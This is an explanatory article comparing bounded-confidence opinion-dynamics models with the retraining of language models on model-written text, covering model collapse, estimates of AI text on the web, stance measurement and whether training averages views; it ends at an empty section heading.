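# Bounded-confidence opinion models and the retraining of language models on their own text

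## How does model-written text return to training, and what is a model's distribution of views?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have published a great deal of text written by these models, and developers use some of it to train new ones. Researchers have studied this loop mainly out of concern that it would make models worse, but it could also change which opinions the models express and how varied those opinions are.

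A separate field, opinion dynamics, offers mathematical models of how views spread through a group. In bounded-confidence models, each person moves towards another's opinion only if it is already within a set distance of their own, and the group ends up in one camp or several depending on that distance. A retraining loop is similar in that existing views shape later ones. However, nobody appears to have fitted a bounded-confidence model to data from retraining, so any comparison has to draw on two literatures that developed separately.

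### One generation of the loop

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives a three-token text the probability

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where each factor is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. Longer texts add more factors. As Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, explain, developers fit the distribution by maximum likelihood: they adjust the model's parameters until the texts in the training corpus become as probable as possible. To write, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different occasions.

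One full cycle of the loop is a generation. A model produces text, and someone publishes or stores it. Then comes selection, which covers every step that decides what survives: a user who asks again until an answer suits, a site that ranks posts, a developer's quality filter. Finally a developer trains the next model on what remains, usually mixed with human text. The fraction of the training text that models wrote is the synthetic share. Xie and Hu write the mixture as

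Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ pₜ,

with D₀ for the distribution of human text, pₜ for that of the current model and λₜ for the synthetic share. Suppose that 60% of human passages on some policy favour it, that 80% of the model's passages do, and that the synthetic share is a quarter. Then 65% of the mixed corpus favours the policy, and a new model that copied its corpus perfectly would favour it at that rate.

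Laboratory versions of the loop are simpler. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model on 8,000 human texts, such as tweets or Reddit posts. They then added 4,000 posts to a common pool, combining new posts written by the model with fresh human ones in a ratio they set. For the next generation, they trained a new base model on 4,000 posts from the pool, and they repeated the process for twenty generations. No person chose among the posts at any point, which the researchers list as a limitation of the study.

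### Three ways back into training

Developers train a modern model in stages, and model-written text enters each stage differently. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. Model-written text enters pretraining through scraped web pages, mostly without a label. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that developers now often have an existing model write those examples. A firm that wants to copy a rival's model can also fine-tune its own on the rival model's outputs.

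In preference training, someone marks one answer as better than another, and the training procedure makes answers of the better kind more probable. Roe and colleagues note that earlier models may write the candidate answers and may also rank them. Developers also collect preferences from users of deployed models, so people judge model output directly.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, expect AI text online to affect pretraining but largely not the later stages, because those rely mostly on newly generated data. That is probably right about the web, but when a model generates the new data, model-written text still enters training, without being published online first. Counts of AI text on the web therefore measure only one of the three routes by which model-written text returns to training.

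Most retraining experiments use fine-tuning because pretraining a model repeatedly costs too much. Roe and colleagues came closer to pretraining by fine-tuning base models on free-form documents, though at a scale many orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining.

### How much of the web models have written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurement so far of how much web text comes from models. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of developers' pretraining text, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited (95% interval 22.9 to 24.4%), as did 32.8% of English-only pages. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and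 early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

The difficulty lies in the detectors, programs that guess from style whether a model wrote a text. They miss some model text and flag some human text, so the raw count of flagged pages obeys

flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate.

On English text, one of the two detectors has a false-alarm rate of roughly 4.5% and a detection rate of roughly 72.5%. If it flagged 25% of pages, the true prevalence would be about 30%. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They take the false-alarm rates from pages archived before 2022, assuming that people wrote practically all of them. A commercial detector supports this assumption, as it flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages.

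The detection rates are less reliable. They come from collections of labelled AI text, some of it written by 2023 models, and the detector caught only 36% of non-English AI text. The two detectors also tend to miss the same texts, which lowers the estimate. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval, and the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high.

Other counts differ partly because they measure different things. Dolezal and colleagues looked only at new pages. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words, and ran a commercial detector on the longest paragraph. By mid-2025 it classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The share across the whole web is lower because most old pages stay up.

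Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) show the same gap within one sample in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In July 2026, 10% of English pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with more than a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. The second figure is based only on pages with a machine-readable date, which according to Pew Research Center make up just 10 to 15% of the total and are not a random subset.

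The estimates of 10% and 32.8% differ widely, though both are for English pages in the same archive, a month apart. Bestvater and colleagues report raw flags without correcting for the detector's errors, but correcting would explain only a small part of the difference. Their detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, when people still wrote nearly all of them. With 1% as the false-alarm rate and the same detection rate of 72.5%, the equation above raises their 10% to about 13%. The rest of the difference must come from sampling, weighting and, above all, how much AI editing a page needs before it is counted. The share is clearly rising, but its estimated level depends a good deal on the definition.

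The share of pages containing AI text also differs from the synthetic share of a training corpus. A page counts once regardless of its length or whether a model wrote all of it or polished a paragraph. Developers also filter and weight what they scrape. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, 11.6% from the most-linked ones, and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours well-linked or institutional sites would therefore take in much less AI text than the overall share of pages would imply.

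### The distribution of views

A model's view distribution on a policy question is the share of its answers at each position on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly in favour). To measure it, researchers could ask the model 1,000 times, in separate conversations, whether the state should pay every adult a basic income, and score each answer. The distribution describes what the model writes when asked, and doesn't show whether the model believes anything.

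After some generations of retraining, the distribution may have changed in several ways. The counts below are invented, and each row after the first shows one possible change from the starting point.

| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Narrowing | 0 | 150 | 700 | 150 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
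| Shift | 50 | 150 | 300 | 320 | 180 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Splitting | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Extremisation | 250 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Narrowing is a fall in the spread of answers, and shift is a change in their average. Splitting empties the middle of the scale and leaves separate camps, which need not be at the ends; the two camps in the table are quite moderate. Extremisation moves answers towards the ends, though some can stay in the middle. These changes can happen together, so a model that came to answer 1 every time would have shifted, narrowed and become extreme.

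Four of the five rows have the same mean, so a study that tracks only the average would report no change in three cases out of four. Adding the standard deviation does little to reveal a split in the distribution. It falls only from 0.27 to 0.25, which suggests a slight narrowing when the middle has in fact vanished, and only the full set of shares shows the split. Kovač and colleagues had a similar problem with political tweets. The average lean drifted towards neutral, and they had to sort the tweets into eight bins to see that neutral tweets were replacing the extreme ones on both sides while the share of moderate tweets held steady.

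Sampling error also depends on the number of answers. If 40% of 1,000 answers fall in the middle, the error on that share is about 3 percentage points either way. With the 250 texts that Kovač and colleagues scored per generation, it is about 6. To check how many answers are enough, *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a study of emotional norms, put one fixed prompt to each model 300 times, drew pairs of smaller samples from the answers, and tested at what sample size the pairs stopped differing.

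Repeating a single prompt also leaves out the variation that comes from wording. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore collected thousands of real requests for writing help ("write a blog about...") and inserted 212 political issues into them. Their experiments used 1,000 of these templates per issue and framing, with five answers to each. They tested eight models from late 2024, and in every one a single stance accounted for at least half the answers on more than 70% of the issues. A model's distribution of views is therefore often concentrated before any deliberate retraining experiment begins.

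### Scoring a stance, and where it goes wrong

The easiest method is the survey item, where the model picks an option and no one has to interpret prose. But people rarely use models that way, and Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same models often took other stances in open-ended writing. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches, using five multiple-choice prompts about each politician's post, plus a free reply and a comment of the kind users add when sharing a post. They then discarded the cases in which the formats disagreed, which makes sense for finding a model's settled stance but would remove some of the variation that a measure of its distribution of views should capture.

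Measuring views in free text requires a classifier, which sorts answers into categories, or a judge model, which is a language model prompted to label or score them. In practice the two overlap. Röttger and colleagues used a Llama model to sort answers into five steps from "only pro" to "only con", plus refusals. Compared with human labels, it scored 0.77 on macro F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1 that weights all categories equally. Most errors confused "only" with "mostly", and the model almost never mistook a pro stance for a con stance. Such a tool is good at detecting a shift between pro and con but poor at detecting extremisation, which is largely a shift from "mostly" to "only".

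Judges' scores can also be off-centre. In a calibration test in *PoliticsBench* (2026), where positive scores mean left-leaning, three judge models gave a clearly left-wing answer an average of 50.1, a clearly right-wing one −62.3, and a deliberately balanced one 15.5. The judges agreed closely on the balanced answer, so averaging their scores did not remove the error. A constant offset like this has little effect on comparisons between generations scored by the same judge, but it matters a great deal for any claim that a model has ended up "neutral".

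Errors on single answers are larger than errors on averages. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between judge scores and human ratings on 100 answers, chosen from the condition where the judges agreed least. Osman and colleagues found their judge right on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. Random scoring errors mostly cancel in a mean, but they spread out a distribution and can make two well-separated camps appear to have views between them.

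### Model collapse

Much of the research on the loop concerns model collapse. The standard definition, from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), is a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set, until the models misrepresent the original data. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning its rare cases. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with far less variance.

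Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is finite sampling, which causes drift, a random change in how common each kind of text is. The second is using a model family too simple for the data, such as fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps. If the humps were two groups of opinions, the fitted curve would put most of its weight in the middle, where hardly anyone's opinion lies. The third is imperfection in the training procedure.

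Later authors have used the term more broadly. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including rising error on real data, shrinking variance, lost tails and the appearance of invented material. They also show how one result can conflate these definitions. In a mathematical example by Shumailov's group, the fitted distribution moves ever further from the original while its variance shrinks to zero. The distance grows because the mean drifts at random, though the shrinking variance can easily be mistaken for the cause. Applied to views, the same process would produce both narrowing and a shift, which have different consequences.

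Kovač and colleagues use the word "collapse" only for harmful losses of quality or diversity and treat changes in political lean separately. This usage is sensible, although the two categories overlap when a model's views narrow, since that is a loss of diversity. Views can narrow while the model's prose stays fluent and its subjects stay varied, and they can shift without any loss. Diversity measures based on meaning don't establish whether views have narrowed either. Dolezal and colleagues found AI-written websites 33% more similar to each other than human-written ones, but their measure compares overall content, and an essay for a policy may resemble an essay against it more than it resembles a recipe.

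Roe and colleagues scored the strength of a trait and the coherence of the text separately, and their results show why both scores are useful. In one fine-tuning run, a superstitious belief in luck grew to nearly the maximum score, but the answers had turned into strings of lucky emojis, so the apparent extremisation was mostly broken text. The same trait also grew stronger under preference training that carried the model's weights over from cycle to cycle, and in most of those runs the answers stayed largely coherent.

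## How does bounded confidence produce one camp or several?

Bounded-confidence models grew out of a puzzle about earlier averaging models. In those models, each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the members' opinions, using fixed weights. If influence reaches widely enough, the group always ends in agreement. Real communities often divide, however, and in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get two camps from such a model.

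Hegselmann and Krause quote the remark in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002). In their model, the weights depend on the opinions themselves, so that people ignore views further from their own than a fixed distance ε, the confidence bound. According to the survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), a group around Guillaume Deffuant presented the idea independently in 2000. The two models differ mainly in who influences whom at each step.

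### Random pairs, or everyone at once

Both models represent people as agents, each with an opinion between 0 and 1. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, two agents picked at random meet at each step. If their opinions xᵢ and xⱼ differ by less than ε, they change to

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

xⱼ′ = xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

and otherwise nothing happens. The number μ, which is at most 0.5, sets how far they move. At μ = 0.5 both land on the midpoint, so with ε = 0.3 two agents at 0.4 and 0.6 would both go to 0.5, while two agents at 0.2 and 0.6 would keep their opinions. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, reason that people whose views are too far apart don't bother to discuss them, perhaps because of conflicting interests or social pressure. They found that μ mainly affects how long the process takes.

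In the Hegselmann-Krause model, all agents update together:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/nᵢ) Σ xⱼ(t),

where the sum runs over the nᵢ agents whose opinions lie within ε of xᵢ(t), including agent i. Each agent therefore moves to the plain average of every view within reach. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, associate simultaneous updating with a panel of experts who meet repeatedly. Random pairs are closer to a large population in which people talk a few at a time.

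### Five agents by hand

Five agents, A to E, start with opinions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The table shows the results of applying the Hegselmann-Krause rule to these starting opinions with a small bound and with a large one.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.450 |
| ε = 0.3, round 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.454 |
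| ε = 0.3, round 2 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.454 |
| ε = 0.6, round 1 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.455 |
| ε = 0.6, round 2 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

With ε = 0.3, B averages the opinions of A, B and C, which gives (0 + 0.25 + 0.5)/3 = 0.25, so B's opinion does not change. C averages B, C, D and E and moves up to 0.563. The gap between B and C grows from 0.25 to 0.313, which exceeds ε, so they ignore each other from then on. After one more round there are two camps, and opinions stop changing. With ε = 0.6, the extremes still can't influence each other in the first round, but B and C average all five opinions. After that round all five are within ε of one another, and they agree in the next.

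At the start of the ε = 0.3 run, each agent was within reach of the next, so a chain of influence connected A to E. The chain broke because C had more agents within reach on one side than on the other. Hegselmann and Krause show that such a break is possible only with five or more agents. In smaller groups, a chain that is unbroken at the start always leads to consensus.

Under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, the outcome also depends on the order of meetings. With ε still at 0.3 and μ at 0.5, if A meets B and then C meets D, the opinions become 0.125, 0.125, 0.625, 0.625 and 0.75, and the group ends as two camps at 0.125 and 0.667. If B meets C first, both move to 0.375, which is more than 0.3 away from A at 0 and from D and E at 0.75, so three camps remain after a single meeting. With ε = 0.6, any order ends with all five at 0.45, as long as every pair keeps getting chances to meet.

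### From individuals to a distribution

A language model has a view distribution but no fixed set of members whose opinions one could follow. The comparable form of these models is therefore the one that tracks the share of the population at each opinion. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner (2003), in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, give it for random pairs that meet at their midpoint. If P(x, t) is the density of agents with opinion x at time t, then

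∂P(x, t)/∂t = ∬ P(x₁, t) P(x₂, t) [δ(x − (x₁ + x₂)/2) − δ(x − x₁)] dx₁ dx₂,

where the integral covers all pairs of opinions less than ε apart. The product P(x₁, t) P(x₂, t) is the rate at which agents with those two opinions meet. The symbol δ is a spike that picks out the cases where its argument is zero. The first δ therefore adds the agents who arrive at x because it is the midpoint of their meeting, and the second removes those who leave x.

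The same idea is easier to follow on a scale with separate positions. Suppose that agents two positions apart meet in between, neighbours do nothing because no position lies between them, and agents further apart ignore each other. The share Pₙ at position n then obeys

dPₙ/dt = 2Pₙ₋₁Pₙ₊₁ − Pₙ(Pₙ₋₂ + Pₙ₊₂).

In one example view distribution, 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of answers are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The share at 0 falls at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The share at 0.25 gains 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08 from meetings between 0 and 0.5 and loses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to meetings with 0.75, a net gain of 0.04. The share at 0.5 gains and loses 0.08, so it doesn't change. By symmetry, the upper half of the scale changes in the same way as the lower half. So at first the shares at the ends shrink, the shares at 0.25 and 0.75 grow, and the share in the middle stays the same.

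Ben-Naim and colleagues analysed the five-position case and found that the population eventually gathers at the one or two positions nearest its average whenever that average lies strictly between the second and fourth positions. Even a population that starts with a quarter of its agents at each end and the rest spread over the other three positions would finish in the centre if its average were 0.5. A population whose average lies close to one end may instead leave a small remnant at the opposite end, too far from everyone else to interact.

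For the Hegselmann-Krause model, Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, divides the scale into numbered classes and lets pⱼ be the share of agents in class j. The agents in class i all head for the local average

Mᵢ = Σ j pⱼ / Σ pⱼ,

where both sums run over the classes at most k steps from i, and k plays the part of ε. If the local average falls between two classes, the agents divide between them: for an average of 3.4, 60% go to class 3 and 40% to class 4. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch version, by contrast, agents who start with the same opinion scatter, because each meets a different partner.

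In both versions, how an agent's opinion changes depends on the current distribution of opinions, which makes the equations nonlinear. Exact solutions exist only in special cases. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) notes that most results for the Deffuant-Weisbuch model come from numerical simulation.

### How many camps form

Nearly all the standard results start with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1. Ben-Naim and colleagues solved their equation numerically for many ranges of starting opinion, and Lorenz ran the class version of Hegselmann-Krause with about a thousand classes. Their results, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, are as follows.

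| Model | ε | Final camps |
|---|---|---|
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | above 0.5 | one |
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | 0.27 to 0.5 | one large central camp, with a tiny one near each end |
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | 0.22 to 0.27 | two large camps, with a tiny one near each end |
| Deffuant-Weisbuch | just below 0.22 | the same, plus a tiny camp in the centre |
| Hegselmann-Krause | above 0.19 | one |
| Hegselmann-Krause | 0.174 to 0.19 | two large camps and a small central one |
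| Hegselmann-Krause | 0.152 to 0.174 | irregular switching between one and three |
| Hegselmann-Krause | 0.1 to 0.152 | three |

Reports on the Deffuant-Weisbuch model sometimes put the limit for consensus near ε = 0.3 instead of 0.5. Weisbuch and colleagues, for instance, observed a single camp at the average opinion for any ε above 0.3. The limits differ because many simulations don't count the tiny camps, each of which holds less than half a percent of the population in the density equation.

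Ben-Naim and colleagues explain why these camps are so small. If distances are measured in units of ε and the ends of the scale lie a short distance δ beyond the reach of the centre, the share of agents in those end strips starts out proportional to δ. It decays like e⁻ᵗ as they meet agents nearer the centre and move inwards. Meanwhile, the width of the central group shrinks like e^(−t/2). The agents still in the end strips lose contact with the central group when its width has fallen to about δ, at which point e⁻ᵗ is about δ². The share left behind is therefore about δ × δ² = δ³.

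Finite populations leave more outliers. Deffuant and colleagues saw a few percent of agents remain near 0 and 1 at some intermediate bounds. *Persuasion dynamics*, a later paper on the model, attributes such outliers to chance, since some agents have their first meetings late, when the main group's opinions are already too far from theirs to influence them.

For smaller bounds, the number of large camps is roughly 1/(2ε), because each camp draws in agents from about ε on either side and so takes up about 2ε of the scale. With ε = 0.1, this gives five camps. The formula slightly overestimates the number when there are many camps, since Ben-Naim and colleagues found large camps about 2.155ε apart, which implies a count nearer 0.46/ε.

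Consensus is possible at lower confidence bounds in the Hegselmann-Krause model than in models where agents meet in random pairs, probably because of agents whose opinions lie between two groups. In a random meeting, such an agent jumps towards one group and may lose contact with the other. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, it averages over everyone within reach, so it stays between the groups and keeps pulling both inwards. Lorenz observed this at ε = 0.17, where three large blocks formed within eight steps, with a small group in each of the two gaps. The small groups slowly drew all the blocks together, although the arrangement had looked final.

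A larger bound therefore doesn't always mean fewer camps. The 2002 paper missed this. Its simulations with 625 agents ended with 38 opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at 0.15 and consensus at 0.25, which suggested that the number of camps falls steadily as ε grows. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) calls the transitions "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic" and reports cases in which a consensus breaks down when ε increases. Finding them all requires exact fractions, because a rounding error can decide whether two agents are within reach of each other. The thresholds in the table are a reliable general guide for large populations, but they don't predict what one small group will do.

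These results also describe equations, not any known group of people. Redner (2018) remarked in *Reality Inspired Voter Models* that extended opinion models of this general kind had not yet been calibrated on real social data.

### How a gap opens and why it lasts

In a uniform distribution, an agent in the interior has as many neighbours above as below, so their pulls cancel. *Shifting consensus in a biased compromise model* (2023) points out that a uniform distribution over an infinite scale is an equilibrium. The equation for separate positions gives the same result, since the gain and the loss are both 2m² when every share equals m. Change has to begin at the ends of the scale, where agents have neighbours on only one side.

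Hegselmann and Krause followed this in a run with 50 evenly spaced opinions and ε = 0.2. The outermost agents moved inwards and bunched together. The bunches then attracted agents from the thinner regions next to them, including some nearer the centre, who moved outwards. The middle emptied, and in the sixth round the population split. (In the limit of a very large population, a bound of 0.2 would just have been enough for consensus.)

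Once two groups are more than ε apart, neither influences the other. Their members move only towards opinions in their own group, so the gap can't close. Groups within ε of each other would keep moving, so the process stops only when every pair of camps is more than ε apart. For the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017) states that at equilibrium any two agents either agree or differ by at least ε. Large camps are usually about 2ε apart, because each has drawn in the agents within ε on both sides.

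Agents who start in an unbroken chain can split into several camps only because they can lose contact. Suppose instead that each agent kept averaging over its first set of neighbours, however far apart their opinions later moved. The weights would then be fixed, and Hegselmann and Krause's result for fixed weights implies that an unbroken chain at the start would be enough for consensus. In the five-agent example with ε = 0.3, all five would end at about 0.48. Opinions would travel along the chain, so agents at opposite ends would not need to hear each other directly. Under bounded confidence the links can break, so a connected start is not enough for consensus, and *Bounded confidence dynamics and graph control* (2020) concludes that only a modified rule could make it enough.

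### The average and the extremes

When two agents meet under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, one agent's opinion rises by as much as the other's falls, so the population's average opinion stays the same. In the five-agent example, it stayed at 0.45 under both orders of meetings. This requires both agents to adjust equally. If only one adjusts, the average changes.

The Hegselmann-Krause rule doesn't always preserve the average opinion. In the example, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.454 with the small bound and to 0.455 with the large one. With ε = 0.3, C had four opinions within reach and gave D's a weight of one quarter, while D had only three within reach and gave C's a weight of one third. Because these weights were unequal, their movements didn't cancel. A distribution that is symmetric around 0.5 keeps its average, since any imbalance on one side is mirrored on the other. The average also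 stays the same when all agents are within reach of each other. Otherwise it can shift, and the shift can become large if agents listen further in one direction than in the other.

Under either rule, a new opinion is always an average of existing ones, so the range of opinion can't widen. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, the spread also shrinks whenever two agents adjust their opinions. If they start a distance d apart, the sum of squared deviations from the population average falls by 2μ(1 − μ)d². The standard deviation falls from 0.289 for a uniform start to 0.165 for two camps of equal size at 0.33 and 0.66, which Weisbuch and colleagues give as typical positions.

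Much of this literature calls the two-camp outcome polarisation, a word that in everyday use suggests people moving towards opposite extremes. In these models, however, the most extreme agents become more moderate as the population splits. If a language model's answers piled up at 0 and 1, that would therefore not be evidence for the standard form of bounded confidence, even if no answers remained in the middle.

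For opinions to become more extreme, a bounded-confidence model needs an additional mechanism, usually repulsion. *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015) mentions variants in which agents attract each other when their opinions are close and repel each other when the difference exceeds a second, higher threshold. Suppose that this threshold is 0.4 and that when two agents further apart than this meet, each moves outwards by 5% of their difference. Agents at 0.25 and 0.75 would move to 0.225 and 0.775, and the push would grow with each further meeting until they reached the ends of the scale.

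A biased choice of whom to follow can also produce extremes, without any repulsion between agents. *A Polarization Opinion Model Inspired by Bounded Confidence Communications* (Cyranka and Mucha, 2023) describes a model in which agents only move towards others, but each picks the partner who most increases the total disagreement in the group, however distant. On a single scale, agents above the average would follow the highest opinion and agents below it the lowest. Only the most radical of the starting opinions survive. This goes beyond bounded confidence because the choice of partner no longer depends on closeness.

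### Other starting points and more than one question

A uniform start is convenient for theory but a poor description of a language model, whose answers often concentrate on one stance, as Röttger and colleagues found. Such a distribution already has a peak, and bounded confidence tends to strengthen peaks. Weisbuch and colleagues give an equation for the density ρ when ε is small:

∂ρ/∂t = −(ε³/2) μ(1 − μ) ∂²(ρ²)/∂x².

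The minus sign in front makes bumps grow, whereas a plus sign would make this a form of diffusion, which flattens them. Opinions that are already common therefore gain still more agents, and the gaps between them deepen. The positions of the final camps then depend on where the bumps started, and even random unevenness in a small sample can matter.

The number of camps also depends on the width of the starting distribution. Lorenz notes that stretching all opinions and the bound ε by the same factor changes nothing, so ε matters only relative to the range of opinions. If a model's answers were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, a bound of 0.1 would cover half their range and produce consensus, as a bound of 0.5 would for answers spread evenly from 0 to 1. With that wider spread, a bound of 0.1 would leave several camps. Unequal bounds, stubborn agents and random noise also change the number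 of camps.

When agents hold opinions on several questions, the result also depends on how distance is measured. With ε = 0.3, an agent in the middle of a single scale can be influenced by opinions across 60% of it. If opinions on two questions are points in a square and distance is measured in a straight line, the same bound covers a circle with 28% of the area. With three questions, it covers only 11% of the cube's volume. A bound that brings nearly everyone together on one question may therefore leave many agents too far apart to interact on three.

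Deffuant and colleagues also tried a version with yes-or-no opinions on many subjects. Two agents interact only if the number of subjects they disagree on is within a threshold, and on each disputed subject one agent may then adopt the other's answer. At an intermediate threshold, between two and seven sizeable camps formed, along with some isolated agents. At a lower threshold, about 500 small camps formed. On average, the camps agreed with each other on about as many subjects as they would have by chance, rather than taking opposite positions on every subject.

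## Does retraining average views?

Describing retraining as a bounded-confidence process requires an agent, an opinion, a confidence bound and a meeting. Stance scores can serve as opinions, but language model training has no good counterpart for the other three.

### Looking for the agents

Texts cannot be the agents in a bounded-confidence model, because an agent's opinion must be able to move, for example from 0.2 to 0.35, and a published text's stance is fixed. They seem the most natural choice because a corpus contains many texts and each expresses a stance. But the next generation's texts are not revised versions of earlier ones, since the new model generates each from scratch after training on the whole corpus.

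Opinion models and retraining can be compared through their distributions alone, without following individuals. Ben-Naim and colleagues describe opinions this way in their density equation, where the gain at position x contains the product P(x₁)P(x₂) because two agents with other opinions can meet and move to x. Retraining has no such term. If the new model copies its corpus, the expected share of texts at x equals the share already there, whatever other views the corpus contains.

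A whole model could also be the agent, with its average stance as its opinion. Developers train models on a web that contains text by other models, which is a little like agents meeting. Suppose one model always writes at 0.8, and the next model's training text comes half from that model and half from people who write at 0.2. The new model's average stance will be 0.5, as if two agents had met halfway, but half its answers will be at 0.2, half at 0.8 and none at 0.5. Training averages the shares of views, whereas bounded confidence averages the views themselves, and researchers who track only the mean can't tell the two apart. Even the mean follows the older averaging rule with fixed weights, because the synthetic share sets the weight regardless of how far apart the views are.

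Developers sometimes average two trained models directly, by averaging their weights. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, points out that this doesn't average the models' outputs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. In tests on 39 pairs of specialist models, merging did the most damage to pairs that had learned contradictory conventions. A developer who refused to merge models that disagree too much would be applying something like a confidence bound, but to weights rather than text.

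That leaves the people who write for the web, who also read what models produce and may change their minds. They could well follow a bounded-confidence model, averaging their views only with views close to their own. If so, the averaging happens among people before training begins, and only evidence about people can confirm it.

### Training reproduces the mix of views

Nothing in ordinary training corresponds to the confidence bound. Suppose that every text on some policy is at either 0.2 or 0.8. Let q be the share of the corpus at 0.8, and p the probability that the model writes at 0.8. Training works by small corrections. Each text at 0.8 raises the model's internal score for that position by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each text at 0.2 lowers it by an amount proportional to p. The corrections balance when

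q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p,

which requires p = q. If the model starts at p = 0.1, a text at 0.8 causes nine times as large a correction as a text at 0.2. The views that a model rarely expresses therefore have the largest effect per text. Under bounded confidence, views that are far enough away have no effect at all.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, derive the same result for a simplified language model with any number of possible next tokens. After training, the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives a more general version, in which training recovers the corpus's next-token probabilities if the model can represent them, and otherwise finds the closest approximation it can represent.

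Whether retraining averages views depends on the training objective. A program trained to output the single number that minimises squared error would answer 0.5 for an evenly divided corpus, because that number is the mean. Language models write numbers as strings of tokens and are trained on the probabilities of those tokens, so they can assign high probability to two separate answers. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) found that models trained this way could capture distributions of numbers, and compared them with Gaussian mixtures, a standard tool for data with several peaks.

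Experiments with contradictory text mostly agree with the theory. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four language models on short biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as their university. All four models began to favor one answer, but in the last few layers of the network, probability moved to competing answers. In models trained without the conflicting biographies, probability stayed concentrated on one answer. The researchers' analysis of the networks suggests that separate circuits may store the competing facts. Two universities have no midpoint, so the experiment can't rule out averaging on a numerical scale. It suggests that conflicting claims can persist side by side, but doesn't show in what proportions.

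*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports a stricter test. Small models were trained on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct version 50% of the probability. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the correct version received 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes this shortfall to the false versions being slightly shorter, and the shortfall roughly halved among versions of equal length. When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct version 59%.

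A settled political position resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, so training should roughly preserve the shares of two camps. But the match isn't guaranteed, since in another experiment the correct version received 55.6% against a single consistent rule, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

### Two camps under each process

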